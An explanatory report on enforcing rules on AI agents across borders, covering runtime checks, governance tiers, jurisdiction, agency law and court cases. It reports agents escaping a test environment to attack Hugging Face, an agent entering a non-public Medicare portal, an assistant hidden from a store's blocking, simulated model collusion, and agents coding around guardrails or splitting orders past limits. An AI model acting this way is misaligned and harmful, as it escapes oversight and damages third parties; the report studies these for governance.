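# Enforcing rules on AI agents that act across legal jurisdictions

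## What does enforcing a rule on AI agents across borders involve?

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from the people it acts for. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use and configures what it may do. These are often the same company. Businesses already use agents to write code, answer customers, negotiate prices and pay for goods. When one company's agent deals with another company's agent in a different country, a single action can fall under the buyer's internal policy, the contract between the firms and the laws of two or three countries. Enforcing any of those rules requires both software that can stop or record the action and the power to hold someone responsible for it, and when the action crosses a border, different parties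 may well control the software and hold that power.

### From the model to the world

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop that plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The language model only produces output. A program called the harness translates that output into an action, such as a database query or a payment order, and translates the outcome back into input for the model. Further software, the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. A purchase therefore starts as a proposal, a few lines naming a seller and an amount, and has no effect until the harness passes it on.

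An enforcement point is a place where the software can stop a proposed action before it takes effect. A check there compares the action with a rule and returns a verdict: allow, deny, or refer to a person.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, argues that enforcement depends largely on where the check sits. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to email customer data makes such an email less likely but cannot block it. A guardrail inside the agent's own code can also fail, because an agent that can write and run code could write code to bypass it. Access control can stop an agent from sending any email by denying it permission, but it usually takes no account of the agent's earlier steps. It can therefore miss a possible leak when an agent reads a customer database and then sends an email, since each step is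 harmless on its own. The paper proposes a check outside the agent that considers the whole execution path, meaning the sequence of steps so far. Nobody can approve that path in advance, because the same agent may take different steps each time it does the same task.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that interact, whether one organisation runs them all or several do. The path of actions is then spread across more than one agent's records. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then hands a task to a trading agent across an information barrier. Neither agent breaks a rule alone, and only someone who can see both agents' paths can detect the breach. A bank can arrange this for its own agents, but two companies would need an agreement because, as Reid and colleagues point out, each firm's logs, identity systems and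 monitoring stay separate unless someone builds a way to join them.

### Preventing, detecting, penalising

Research on rules for interacting software agents long predates agents driven by language models. That literature distinguishes regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from enforcement in a narrow sense, which responds to a violation after someone detects it (*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, 2015). This report uses "enforcement" in a wider sense that has three stages: preventing violations, detecting those that occur, and penalising them.

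A railway can prevent fare-dodging with a barrier that opens only for a ticket. Without a barrier, it needs a guard to find passengers who have not paid, a fine, and some further step against those who refuse to pay it. *Governing Governance* (2017), which uses the train example, names two drawbacks of regimentation, the use of hard constraints like the barrier: somebody has to be able to build the constraint, and it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency. Penalties still let an agent break the rule, and *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes them as working by encouraging compliance the next time.

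Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter an AI agent as they deter an employee, and that an agent's identity may be short-lived. But *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that reliably enforced sanctions can change what agents do. Language models played two firms that repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, a setting in which earlier work had found models dividing the market between them. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of models. With no governance, severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs, and a written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. In the third condition, severe collusion fell to 5.6% when a separate program opened cases based on public market outcomes and applied sanctions from a published schedule.

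In the simulation, enforcing the rule achieved what writing it down had not. But the simulated regulator could observe every market outcome and sanction either firm. Real regulators lack these advantages, particularly when the firms are in different countries.

Prevention also matters more when an action reaches outside the company, because a firm that has committed to a deal or sent data to another organisation cannot reverse the step alone. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility, and the remedies they list (cooperation, contractual disputes, the courts) all proceed at the speed of people or legal processes.

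### Three legal powers, and where they stop

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for a legal order's power to make rules, decide cases or compel obedience, and also for the territory in which it holds that power. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the three powers from an influential American restatement of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. Lawyers distinguish the three because each is governed by different rules.

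A state's power to make rules extends well beyond its territory. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of its guide to international law, lists five recognised grounds for this power, including conduct on the state's territory, conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there, and the nationality of the person acting. Two or three states can easily have grounds to regulate the same sale. How close the link must be is disputed. Ryngaert, for instance, doubts whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account is a close enough link for the United States to regulate the transaction.

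A state can compel obedience mainly within its own territory. According to the American Society of International Law, the United States may enforce a foreign judgment against assets on its soil even if it had no power to make rules for the parties. But it may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if the American court had full power over the parties. Police likewise infringe another state's sovereignty if they investigate or make arrests there without its consent.

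Software can enforce a rule only on the systems its operator controls, wherever they are. A retailer in Singapore can block its own agent's order to a German supplier no matter where the servers are, because the retailer controls the program, but it can't block anything inside the supplier's systems, even if the supplier is next door. A state's power depends mostly on territory. It can compel any company on its territory, but to act against a foreign agent it must either go through something within its reach, such as a local office, bank account, hosting firm or payment company, or ask the other state for help.

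For agents, little exists to support that help. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent identity in China, notes that an identity verified under Chinese institutions does not carry over to the European framework for electronic identity, and that no agreements on mutual recognition of agent identities exist yet. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) stresses that current protocols can establish that an agent was authorised in the technical sense, but not who is legally responsible for it.

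### Who can act: three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets their permissions, can inspect and halt any of them, and can add controls without anyone else's consent.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. Each organisation governs only its own agents, while a shared framework governs interactions between different organisations' agents. The participants or a mediating platform can run this framework, which includes an agreement on matters such as liability and disputes, and an infrastructure of message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Reid and his co-authors compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two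 national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework connects them.

In open environments, no party has the authority to issue identities to everyone or order a shutdown, so a deployer can control only its own agents. It can limit them to a few tools and narrow tasks, or let them deal only with counterparties that have adopted the same voluntary standards. The second option requires registers and reputation systems that are largely immature.

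These tiers are defined by the number of organisations involved, and any of them can span several countries. A multinational that owns all its agents is under singular governance but may still be subject to five legal systems. Federated governance is useful across borders because a marketplace can suspend a member's agents under its own terms, without going to court in either country. The strength of that sanction depends on how much the member wants to stay in the marketplace.

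### An invented purchase

A made-up transaction helps compare the mechanisms. A retailer in Singapore wants contact details of potential customers in Europe. Its purchasing agent finds a German firm offering a file of them, negotiates with that firm's selling agent and agrees on a price of $48,000. The purchasing agent then delegates the payment, passing on the task and the authority for it, to a payment agent that a third company hosts in the United States. The payment agent pays the German firm, and the file goes to Singapore. Four rules apply, in simplified form.

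| Rule | Where it comes from in the example | What a check has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase may not exceed $50,000 | The retailer's own policy | The full price, and the limit in force at that moment |
| Personal data may leave the European Union only on a lawful basis | European Union law | Whose data it is, what it is for, and whether the stated ground holds |
| The payee may not appear on a sanctions list | Law that binds the payment company in the United States | Who the payee really is, and the current list |
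| The retailer must keep records of the purchase for five years | Law that binds the retailer in Singapore | Which records count, and what to do if a person in the file asks for erasure |

Even a spending limit is harder to enforce than it looks. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent authorized to spend $20,000. Partway through several days of negotiation, the buyer corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The seller's agent cannot detect that the limit was exceeded, and the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

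The invented purchase counts as federated if the three companies have signed common terms, and as open otherwise. The parts of such a purchase already exist, but the full example is somewhat ahead of current practice. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. They report that agents from the vendor Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still bargain on the supplier side. Agent payments are further along. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

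### Six mechanisms

Official texts leave the choice of mechanism largely open. The European Union adopted its AI Act before agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the way it allots monitoring and enforcement can suit them badly. The risk framework of the American standards institute NIST and the agent certification standard AIUC-1 state what an enforcement layer must achieve and, as *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes, deliberately do not prescribe how. Deployers have six broad options:

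- A fixed rule check, or deterministic check, tests recorded facts against an exact rule and always returns the same verdict for the same inputs.
- Composable constraints are rules in a form that software can combine, with a defined result when one allows an action and another forbids it.
- A probabilistic evaluator is a model that estimates whether an action breaks a rule, and it is wrong at some measurable rate.
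- Human approval holds an action back until a person has decided on it.
- A cryptographic audit record stores an action and the verdict on it in such a way that others can detect later changes.
- Governance by agreement among many parties puts a decision to a consensus procedure, which lets several organisations settle on one result although some may fail or lie.

Different enforcement methods can be used together. AgentBound, the design in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), uses deterministic checks alongside a formal method for combining policies, and adds signed receipts. These methods fail in different ways, so comparing them takes more than one measure.

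### Yardsticks

A false permit occurs when a check allows a forbidden action, and a false refusal occurs when it blocks a permitted one. The false permit rate is the share of forbidden actions that the check allows, and the false refusal rate is the share of permitted actions that it blocks. Because the denominators differ, equal rates can produce very different numbers of errors. Suppose agents propose 1,000 purchases, 20 of which break a rule, and a check errs 5% of the time in each direction. It blocks 19 of the 20 forbidden purchases, but also 49 of the 980 lawful ones. Nearly three quarters of the 68 blocked purchases are therefore lawful, and reviewers will learn to expect that most blocked purchases are.

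Error rates describe only the rules that a mechanism addresses, so the share of rules covered is a separate measure. For example, a flawless check of the $50,000 limit covers one of four rules and does not determine whether the contact data may leave Europe.

Resistance to tampering concerns who could alter the check, the facts fed into it or the record it leaves, and whether anyone would notice. Verifiability by outsiders means that someone who does not trust the deployer can confirm that a check ran and what verdict it returned. A check can have one property without the other. For example, a retailer may secure its checking software against every intruder, while the German seller or a regulator in Berlin still has to take the retailer's word for the verdict.

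Delay is the time a mechanism adds between when an action is proposed and when it takes effect. Agents that trade in seconds gain little from a check that takes a day. But Reid and colleagues recommend adding a delay, a clearance period before a transaction becomes final, because that may be the only time a principal can stop the transaction without asking anyone abroad.

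## Whose law applies, and who can be made to answer?

At least three jurisdictions, the European Union, Singapore and the United States, have a claim to regulate the Singapore retailer's purchase of European contacts. To act on that claim, a court or regulator must link the software's actions to a person or company within its reach.

### Several laws for one sale

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act applies the Act to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the Union, and to foreign providers or deployers when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The retailer has no office in Europe, but its agent's output includes an offer and an acceptance that the German firm acts on in Germany, so the retailer is plausibly a deployer under the Act.

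A lawyer for the retailer could dispute that. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, which is narrower than output that happens to end up there. If intent is required, the Act might not cover a company whose agent unexpectedly makes a deal with a European supplier. It would probably still cover the retailer, which sent its agent to look for European contacts.

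Even then, the Act would require little. Its heavier duties apply to uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and buying a marketing list is not one of them. Article 50 entitles people to know when they are dealing with an AI system, but here the other negotiator is also an AI agent.

Data protection law matters more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds the German seller because it is a German business. Under Article 3, it also binds companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the Union, and the retailer wants the file for that purpose. Singapore's data protection statute covers what the retailer does with the file at home, and American sanctions law binds the payment company. These duties can conflict, but each falls on somebody in the chain.

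European lawmakers have made their rules somewhat easier to enforce against foreigners. Foreign providers of high-risk systems, and of most general-purpose models, must appoint a representative in the Union. The GDPR has a similar requirement, with an exception for occasional processing, which would probably apply to the retailer if it regularly marketed to Europeans. A representative gives regulators a local contact, but they still have nothing to seize if the company has no European assets.

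### Before the act or after it

The EU's AI Act is largely product law. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess its risks, document how it works and show that it conforms to the Act's requirements. These duties take effect in stages. The United States has no general federal counterpart. Its agencies, state attorneys general and private companies mostly sue after the fact, under older statutes on hacking, consumer protection or nuisance.

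The contrast is only partial, since the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation after an injury. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The retailer could not claim under it, because only natural persons can.

Rules that apply only once a product is released leave a gap for agents, which can reach outside systems before then. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. If an unreleased model escapes a developer's test environment into another company's server, it has not been put on the market, and it is unclear whether the escape turns a laboratory test into testing in real-world conditions. The incidents of June and July 2026, described below, involved models of this kind.

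A lawsuit does not depend on a product launch, but it requires a defendant and a harm that someone has noticed. It also comes too late to retrieve a file that has already left the country.

### From the agent's act to a person

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and long-standing rules determine when the agent's acts bind the principal. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be sued and has no money. Courts can still apply these rules by analogy, or reach a similar result by treating the software as a tool of whoever uses it.

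Suppose the purchasing agent had agreed to pay $52,000, despite the retailer's limit of $50,000. Under actual authority, the retailer is bound only by what it permitted, so the German seller would lose. Apparent authority depends on what the retailer led the seller to believe. If the retailer presented the agent as its buyer and gave no sign of a limit, a common-law court would probably hold it to the price, because a private limit does not bind a seller who had no way of knowing about it.

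The retailer could also bind itself afterwards by ratifying the deal, which means adopting an act it had not authorised. It would do this if it learned of the price and still loaded the contacts into its marketing system.

Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care in choosing, configuring and supervising its agent, not on the agent's authority. It can therefore make the retailer liable to people who never dealt with it, such as those whose details leak from the file. A retailer with a sound spending limit but poor data security might win the dispute over the price and still be liable for the leak.

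Each country has its own version of these rules, and it is not obvious which one applies. Under Rome I, the EU regulation on which law applies to contracts, a German court would usually apply the law of the seller's country if the parties had not chosen one. But the regulation expressly excludes the question of whether an agent can bind a principal to a third party, so national rules have to decide it. A court in Singapore could apply entirely different rules. The companies can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing in writing whose messages bind whom, which is one attraction of a marketplace with common terms.

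The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a small claim that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him that he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

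*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, although it is often cited as if it had settled the matter. Attribution was easy because one company ran one chatbot on its own website, and the customer lived in the same country. The decision shows that blaming the software is a poor defence, but it did not address who is responsible when several companies' software contributed to the harm.

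California has since put that narrower point into a statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute creates no new ground for liability, and defendants may still contest causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. When a long chain of companies is involved, each can use that last defence to blame another.

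Sometimes the legal result depends on what a person knew, as well as on whose act it was. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at roughly 250 times the market rate. The exchange's operator reversed the trades and argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. The majority considered what the programmer knew, up to the time of the trades, and upheld the claim against the exchange. Its reasoning relied on the programs being deterministic, so that they did only what the programmer had set them to do. An agent driven by a language model works out its terms during the negotiation. If the German seller's agent had offered the file for $48 instead of $48,000, perhaps no programmer would ever have thought about such a price.

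### Who "accessed" Amazon?

A US appeals court reached a less intuitive answer in *Amazon v Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for a user. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* recounts that Amazon had told Perplexity its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity chose not to have the browser announce when the assistant was active. Announcing this would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but stays kept it from taking effect.

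The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction on 4 August 2026. The federal statute applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorisation, so Amazon first had to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser, on the user's machine, communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and that the AI agent was "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", as quoted in Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

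The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability and limited their holding to the record before them. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

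The decision makes liability under the hacking statute depend a good deal on how a company's product connects to other computers. If Perplexity ran the same assistant on its own servers and connected them directly to Amazon, the court's main reason would no longer apply, although the user might notice no difference. The payment agent in the invented purchase does run on its host's servers, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the American payment company would more plausibly count as having "accessed" a bank's computers than the retailer that gave the order.

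Assembly Bill 316 would not have helped Amazon, because Perplexity successfully argued that the user had accessed the store, not that the AI had acted alone. Amazon can still pursue claims in contract and tort, and the case has gone back to the district court. For a platform abroad, a contract claim may be more useful anyway, because it does not require extending a hacking statute to a new kind of software.

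### Where delegation breaks the chain

Suppose the German seller's agent supplies details of an account whose owner is on the American sanctions list, and the payment agent pays into it. The sanctions authority has a fairly simple case, because American sanctions law allows civil penalties without proof of fault. The authority can penalize the payment company whether or not the company's agent could have caught the problem, and it doesn't have to work out which of the three agents made the mistake.

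To get its $48,000 back, the retailer has to work out what it authorised. It authorised a purchase, but it may never have authorised its agent to hand the payment to another company. The common law generally requires the principal's permission before a human agent delegates its authority, and a deployer who lets software choose a payment service may never have considered whether to give that permission. If the retailer did give it, it still has to show what limits were passed on with the task. The payment agent may have received an amount and an account number but nothing about the seller's identity.

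Knowledge is scattered in the same way. The seller knows who owns the account, the retailer knows whom it meant to pay, and the payment company has the current sanctions list. Each company can truthfully say that its agent acted correctly on the information it had. To show negligence, a claimant needs all three companies' logs, which are held in three countries.

Contracts may then move the loss to a party that had little control over it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can settle whether the provider or the retailer pays, but it can't remove the German seller's rights against either, because the seller never agreed to it. If the retailer's agent picked the payment company without a contract, the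 clause doesn't create one between the retailer and that company.

The most robust solution is to place strict liability on one identifiable company, as sanctions law does. A regulator can enforce it without reconstructing the chain, and the company that pays can try to recover the money from the others. However, the liable company will refuse many lawful payments to protect itself, and it may be the wrong one to carry the risk if another company could more easily have prevented the error.

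### Names and registers

Before anyone can argue about authority, they have to know whose agent they are dealing with. Part of Amazon's complaint about Comet was that it could not tell. The problem was worse at RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Dickinson Wright reports that an attack in May 2026 involving hundreds of packages forced the registry to stop accepting new accounts for a time. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents because package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. Such clues are a weak basis for a lawsuit, and an even weaker one for a request to a foreign government.

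In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed more formal arrangements. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes Warner's discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, released on 29 June. It would let consumers appoint an agent of their choice to deal with any online platform that has at least 50 million American customers. The user would have to authorise the agent expressly, and the authority would have to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (CBS News) reports that Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents and fiduciary-like duties of loyalty.

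Those requirements match the older rules on authority quite well. A documented authorisation is evidence of actual authority. If the other side can read its scope, the principal can rely on a limit that would otherwise have stayed private. A reliable record of revocation would help when a principal lowers a spending limit mid-negotiation, as in Reid and colleagues' example.

The retailer could use a register to find out whom to sue over the payment, but registration would not give a court in Singapore access to that company's assets. Registration also works only for agents whose operators want others to recognise them. An agent that has escaped from a test, for example, will not present a credential. Registration would still help in practice because a platform could turn away every agent without a credential, provided that it can tell an unregistered agent from a person using a browser. A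 national register, like China's verified identities, would be of little use abroad unless other countries accepted its entries.

### Two intrusions in 2026

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally got into other organisations' computer systems. No customer had sent them, so it was easy to establish that they were OpenAI's. The two best-documented cases differ in who discovered the intrusion first.

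In the July intrusion, agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and California alleges that roughly 700 agents took part. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and coverage in *Fortune* date it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

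In the June intrusion, an agent researching medical spending gained access from overseas to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI has said that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out documents that the government tabled in parliament in November, which show how the news passed from one institution to the next.

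| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
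| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 97 |

Nobody noticed the intrusion for up to 54 days. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, and the warning took another nine days to reach the top of the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained, with some reason, about OpenAI's delay and its use of a public mailbox. He also acknowledged that the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia learned of it because OpenAI, a foreign company, reviewed its own logs and decided to report the intrusion.

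Albanese first responded by speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September he also promised advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. No prosecution followed, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

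That account also states that the agent broke no current law. Albanese has not confirmed this, and he did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason. Australia's Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence when a person intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend the actions its models took. Even if a prosecutor showed that OpenAI ran the agent, they could have trouble finding anyone with the required intent and knowledge.

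### New offences, and a lawsuit at home

Lawmakers in both countries have responded by looking for offences that do not require a person to have intended the intrusion. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which it has not published. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct if the company does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Prosecutors would then have to examine the company's precautions, for which there is evidence, instead of its intentions.

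In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face both civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group. The bill was still pending when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November, and President Trump has repeatedly opposed further AI regulation.

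The developer test would change the legal position more. A laboratory that evaluates its models for hacking ability would struggle to claim that it had no reason to know of that ability. This could also give developers a reason to test less, unless courts treated a failure to test as a failure to take reasonable precautions.

In Australia, the review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also suggested legal protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog that summarises the official documents. That combination is sensible because in June the only party with the evidence had the most to lose by sharing it. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose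 penalties and have the country's AI Safety Institute assess models independently.

A new regulator in Canberra will have considerable leverage over a foreign company that sells in Australia, as OpenAI does, but would have very little over a developer with no Australian business whose agent happened to access an Australian server.

California doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI is based there. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint also cites the access to non-public data on Australian government websites. California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It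 also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and the safeguards it has added, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The complaint's figure of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing, and is not a count of confirmed attacks.

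California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court might count misleading statements separately and reach a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is seeking an injunction. The injunction probably matters most to organisations abroad. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would protect a server in Canberra as much as one in San Francisco, even though Australia is not a party to the case and could not ask the court to enforce the order.

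## What can a fixed rule check decide?

A fixed, or deterministic, rule check works best for rules about amounts, names, dates and the order of events. Software can use it to block, in a fraction of a second, an order above $50,000, and anyone with the same facts and the same rule can repeat the check later. But a fixed check can't establish whether the facts are true, or whether the rule matches the law it is meant to enforce.

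### One check, step by step

The check begins when an agent's harness is about to call a tool, for example to place an order. Software at the enforcement point intercepts the call and holds it. By then the proposal is a structured request rather than free text, with separate fields for the seller, the price and so on. The software gathers any other facts the rule needs, such as the current spending limit. A policy engine, the program that applies the rules, evaluates the facts and returns a verdict. The enforcement point then passes the call on, blocks it or holds it for a person. Finally, the software records the verdict, the facts and the version of the rule.

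AgenticRei, the prototype in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, follows this sequence for both tool calls and messages between agents. If the engine crashes, runs out of time or finds no matching rule, AgenticRei denies the request. The log includes a hash of the policy files, which identifies the rules in force, but it stores only the names of the attributes in each request, not their values. An auditor could see that a request had a price but not what the price was, so they couldn't repeat the check from the log alone.

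The hypothetical purchase needs at least two such checks, at different companies. The retailer in Singapore checks the spending limit before its agent accepts an offer, and the payment company in the United States checks the payee before sending money.

```
check_limit(order):
    limit = read the spending limit in force now
    total = order.price + order.fees
    if limit or total is missing:   return REFER
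    if total > limit:               return DENY
    return ALLOW

check_payee(payment):
    holder = look up the verified holder of payment.account
    list   = fetch the current sanctions list
    if holder or list is missing:   return REFER
    if holder is on list:           return DENY
    return ALLOW
```

The German firm asks for $48,000 with no fees. The total is below the $50,000 limit, so the first check returns ALLOW. The payment company finds that the account belongs to the German firm, which is not on the sanctions list, so the second check also returns ALLOW.

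If the seller adds a $3,000 licence fee, the total rises to $51,000, the first check returns DENY, and the order never reaches the payment company. A check of the price alone would have allowed the order.

### When one action is not enough

The agent could still overspend by buying the file in two halves at $30,000 each. Both orders would pass, because the check is applied to each one separately. To catch this, a rule has to depend on what the agent has already done.

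Kaptein and colleagues describe such rules as functions. In slightly simplified notation, a policy is

```
π(A, P, s, Σ) = v,   where 0 ≤ v ≤ 1
```

and v is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy.

| Input | Meaning | In the split purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and registered details, such as its owner and purpose | The retailer's purchasing agent |
| P | The partial path, meaning the steps the agent has completed so far | Includes the first order for $30,000 |
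| s | The proposed next action, whose outcome is still unknown | The second order for $30,000 |
| Σ | Organisational state, meaning facts that the organisation holds about all its agents | Orders that the retailer's other agents have placed with the same seller |

A policy against splitting orders returns 1 if the orders in P and the proposed order together exceed $50,000, and 0 otherwise. If a different agent placed the first order, that order won't appear in P, so the policy has to check Σ. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

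The same inputs must always produce the same v, since otherwise nobody could verify a logged decision by repeating it. Most practical policies return only 0 or 1, but Kaptein and colleagues include some with graded results. When an agent tries to send data outside the company, one such policy divides the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the highest level on the scale. If that data is level 3 on a five-level scale, the score is 0.6. The score is called a probability, but nobody has measured how often such messages turn out to be leaks. Someone also has to decide which score is high enough to block the message.

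Checking the whole path at every step would be slow, so the paper proposes a running summary that includes facts like the number of steps and whether a person has given approval. For the split purchase, the summary would include total spending so far. If two agents that share a total propose $30,000 orders at the same moment, both checks may read a total of zero and return ALLOW. The software can avoid this by reserving the money as part of the check, as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card.

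Σ covers only one organisation. If the retailer splits its payments among three payment companies, none of them can calculate the total without the others' records. Companies in different countries may also need a legal basis for sharing those records.

### What a monitor cannot guarantee

Even a monitor with a complete record of the past can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it before a step that would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules requiring that some bad thing never happen.

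The proof follows from three constraints on the monitor. It observes only one run of the program, so each run must satisfy or break the rule on its own, without comparison to other possible runs. The monitor also has no information about later steps. It can't allow a violation on the assumption that the program will make up for it later, because the program might stop first. Finally, it must reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, meaning that every forbidden run reaches a point after which nothing can repair the violation.

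"Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property, and a monitor for it needs to store only whether the program has read a file. The retailer could use the same rule to stop its agent from contacting outside parties after it opens the customer file.

Schneider gives an example of a duty that such a monitor can't enforce: a seller must provide a service after the customer pays. The monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else after payment, but the program may stop without providing the service. The service could always arrive later, so the violation never becomes final. In the invented purchase, the German firm's duty to deliver the file has this form. So does the retailer's duty to erase a person's details on request, if that duty has no deadline.

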